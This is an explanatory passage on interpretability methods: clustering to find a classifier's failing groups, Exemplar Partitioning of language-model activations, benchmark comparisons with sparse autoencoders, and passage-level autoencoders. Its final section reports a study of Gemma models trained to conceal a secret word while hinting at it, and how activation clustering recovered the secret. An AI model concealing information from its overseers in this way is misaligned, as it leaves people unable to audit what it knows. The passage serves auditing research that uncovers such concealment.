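Some of these clusters would be hard to interpret by eye. Among 1,000 blond people, 60 would be men, and one cluster would contain about 53 of them along with some 325 women, so someone looking through it might not think of "blond men". The cluster accuracies still revealed a problem, because the classifier was right about 95.7% of all faces but only 56.7% of those in its worst cluster. Even that figure understated the problem, since the classifier's accuracy on blond men was 40.3%.

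The skin lesions provide the best example of discovery. About half of the benign photographs in the collection showed a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. George separated these from the rest, and in 70% of runs it also divided the photographs without a patch into two clusters. In one of these two clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for a diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The clustering used neither patch labels nor biopsy records, so the biopsy records were an independent check on the clusters.

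Sohoni and colleagues measured the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. It was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the benign lesions that had patches, and 0.875 when the benign lesions were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. A hospital that used the overall figure to set its alarm threshold could miss more cancers among the difficult cases than it intended.

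### Using the groups to improve the classifier

Sohoni and colleagues then trained new classifiers to do as well as possible on the worst cluster. Accuracy on the worst labelled group of birds rose from 63.3% to 76.2%, and accuracy on blond men from 40.3% to 53.7%. Even clusters that mixed the target group with many other photographs were useful. Retraining brought no clear improvement on the skin lesions, where the clusters matched the groups much better. Purer clusters do not guarantee a larger gain, because some groups may be hard to classify however much weight they receive in training.

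For the faces, Sohoni and colleagues got much better clusters by replacing the classifier's vectors with those of BiT, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. The best cluster was now 93% blond men, and the retrained classifier correctly classified 87.3% of blond men, close to the 89.3% achieved by training with the true group labels. On the other collections, the failing classifier's own vectors gave better results.

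The BiT clusters describe the photographs more than they describe the classifier, since BiT is a separate network and did not produce the classifier's mistakes. This hardly matters for improving the classifier, but a cluster from another network is only a hypothesis about which concepts the classifier has, and it needs to be tested on the classifier itself.

### A dictionary made of examples

Language models need methods that can handle millions of vectors. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses a simple one called leader clustering. It subtracts a fixed centre $\mu$ from each activation $a$ and scales the result to length 1:

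$$\phi(a)=\frac{a-\mu}{\|a-\mu\|}.$$

The first activation becomes an *exemplar*, the fixed representative of a region. Every later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the two are close enough, and otherwise becomes an exemplar itself. The process stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

The researcher chooses a distance threshold instead of the number of clusters, K. Rumbelow sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between sampled activations, and a lower percentile gives more and smaller regions. With the same percentile on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, chat transcripts produced 89 regions, math problems 54 and code 42. These numbers depend on both the stopping rule and the text, so they don't show how many concepts the model has for each subject.

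A centroid may not be a vector the model produced, and it can move as its region grows. Fixed exemplars avoid both problems. When Rumbelow used running averages instead, a few regions often drifted towards the overall mean and took in most of the data.

However, the regions depend on the order in which the activations arrive. Suppose three activations point at 0, 25 and 50 degrees, and the threshold is 30 degrees. If they arrive in that order, the activation at 0 degrees starts a region, the one at 25 degrees joins it, and the one at 50 degrees starts a second region. If the activation at 25 degrees arrives first, all three belong to one region.

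Rumbelow estimates which regions would survive a different order without having to build the dictionary again. If region $i$ has $|C_i|$ members, and $c_i$ is the length of the average of their scaled vectors, the estimate is

$$D_i=\log_{10}\left(|C_i|\,c_i^2\right).$$

The value of $c_i$ is 1 when all members point in the same direction and falls as they spread out. A region with 100 members and a $c_i$ of 0.5 gets an estimate of about 1.4, as does one with 31 members and a $c_i$ of 0.9. Large, compact regions score highest because a change in membership affects their averages the least.

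In tests with five data orders, the rank correlation between $D_i$ and repeatability was about 0.68. The 20% of regions with the highest $D_i$ had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with their partners in other runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest 20%. $D_i$ can therefore help set aside unreliable regions with little computation, although a region in the middle of an evenly filled cloud could also have many members and a high $D_i$.

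Like any partition, the method puts each item in only one region, so a concept shared by items in different regions may have no region of its own. Rumbelow demonstrates this with prompts such as "40 (blue) red". A coarse dictionary grouped the prompts by their last colour. A finer one separated every ordered pair of colours, but no single region contained all the prompts with blue in brackets.

### Detecting known concepts

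AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well a method detects a given concept in a text. Its 500 concepts include "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person". Each has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half with the concept and half without.

Rumbelow scored a text by the highest cosine between any of its tokens' activations and a region's average vector. For each concept, she computed this score for every region, picked the region that worked best on the training texts, and measured its AUROC on the test texts. These are the results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a version trained to follow instructions:

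| Method | How it uses the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Probe and DiffMean (same score) | Fit a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | Picks the best region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Fits a classifier to word counts | 0.931 |
| Prompt stating the concept | Not at all | 0.921 |
| SAE, 16,384 features | Picks the best feature | 0.911 |
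| SAE, same number of features | Not at all; uses the feature paired with the concept | 0.755 |

The supervised methods did best, as expected when labels are available. Exemplar Partitioning came close, but it also used labels, since picking the best of 5,796 regions for each concept requires 144 labelled texts. In the two SAE rows, picking the best feature raised the score from 0.755 to 0.911.

The low score of 0.755 is surprising because AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of these SAE features. If the descriptions were accurate, each concept's own feature should detect it well. Apparently, many descriptions fit another feature better, or the test texts express the concept in ways the original feature doesn't respond to.

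A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words and has no access to the model's activations, beat the best SAE features and scored only 0.006 below Exemplar Partitioning. Most of the concepts must therefore be easy to recognise from vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that the model represents anything more abstract.

Rumbelow also tried replacing each region's average with its exemplar's own vector, the activation of a single token. With 5,796 regions, this lowered the score from 0.937 to 0.832, so averaging helped a great deal. With 18,674 regions, the score fell only from 0.930 to 0.914, about the same as for the best SAE features. A large enough collection of single activations seems to include a good detector for most of these concepts.

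In a separate test, Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict properties such as topic or sentiment from the share of a text's tokens in each region. With 203 regions, the classifiers were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for classifiers that read the full activations. With 20,295 regions, accuracy was about 87%, or 90.5% of the full-activation figure. If guessing would be right half the time, the larger set of regions kept about 80% of the full activations' improvement over guessing.

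The choice of task strongly affects such comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing with SAE features, all scores on one dataset are at least 0.99, while scores on another range from 0.55 to 0.86, so only the harder dataset leaves much room for one method to beat another.

### Concepts without their usual words

A harder test is to remove the words that usually signal a concept. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers backtracking, when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Models often write "wait" at such points, so an SAE may learn a feature for that word rather than for backtracking. That feature would be active on "Please wait by the entrance" but not on a sentence about turning back from a blocked road.

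Ordinary SAEs have to reconstruct the representation of each token, including information about the exact wording. Wang and colleagues instead trained SAEs on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average for the passage itself. Their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average for the neighbouring passage, which the language model processes separately. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but not all their wording, so Cross-Chunk should favour features that represent the subject.

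On a nine-billion-parameter model, Mean-Chunk detected 66% of backtracking passages after the researchers removed the cue words, while two kinds of token-level SAE detected less than 5%. A feature that was always active would detect 100%, so the false-alarm rate also matters. Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

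The researchers also judged 1,000 random features from each dictionary. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strong examples shared a meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation mark could explain. By this test, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Both SAEs used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the difference reflects what each was trained to reconstruct. If an ordinary SAE finds mostly words and spellings, that is therefore weak evidence that the model represents nothing more abstract.

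### Finding unknown concepts

*Position* (2025) argues that tests with known concepts miss the main strength of SAEs, which is finding concepts that the researcher did not specify in advance. The paper accepts that SAEs often lose to simpler methods on known concepts, but suggests using them to look for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs, predict health outcomes or reveal spurious correlations in medical models.

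A probe for copyright tags would have easily found the tag in the horse photographs, but only if someone had thought to train one. Labels for biopsies would have exposed the problem with the skin lesions just as directly. Once an unsupervised method has suggested a concept, researchers can collect labels and use a supervised method to measure it more accurately.

The argument doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery, only that losing to a probe on known concepts may not count against them. A proper test would compare SAEs with other ways of finding unknown concepts, such as clustering the activations, clustering the raw inputs or reading examples. It would also count false leads, because a method that suggests 1,000 concepts, of which five prove important, is much less useful than one that suggests ten including the same five.

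A discovery method is easier to score when the experimenter has hidden something for it to find. For this purpose, Cywiński and colleagues trained 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it in 2025, each to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "book", without ever using it.

Rumbelow applied Exemplar Partitioning to 500 conversations with each version. She used only the activations at two fixed formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, so the tokens themselves could not contain the secret. She then ran the original Gemma model on the same conversations and kept the regions that contained activations from the altered model but none from the original. This control is useful because both models received the same earlier hints. To label a region, she ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the region's average.

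In 17 of the 21 versions, the secret was among the top four tokens for at least one of these regions, and in 12 it ranked first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians", which brings the total to 19. Nothing recognisable turned up for "rock" or "salt". Chance can't explain this, because the dictionaries had at most 121 regions and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a random ranking would put a given token in some region's top four well under 1% of the time.

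But Rumbelow chose which region to report after searching the list for the secret. An investigator who didn't know the word would have to decide which region to trust. She also tested an automatic rule that uses only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the altered model. In 13 of the 21 versions, the secret was among the top four tokens of one of those regions. The rule missed "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", although other regions in those dictionaries revealed these words or closely related ones.

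The layer also matters. For "gold", the secret ranked at or near the top in layers 28, 32 and 36, but more than 8,000 tokens ranked above it in layer 24 and more than 89,000 in layer 40. The main test used layer 32. An investigator who searched every layer would have many more candidates to check.

In a small test closer to real use, Rumbelow took the top tokens from the region with the largest excess and gave them to a model that was trying to guess the secret. The tokens helped with "gold", "smile" and "moon", but made the guesses worse for "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the tokens were words like "Sure" and "OK". For "flag", the guesser often answered "banner".
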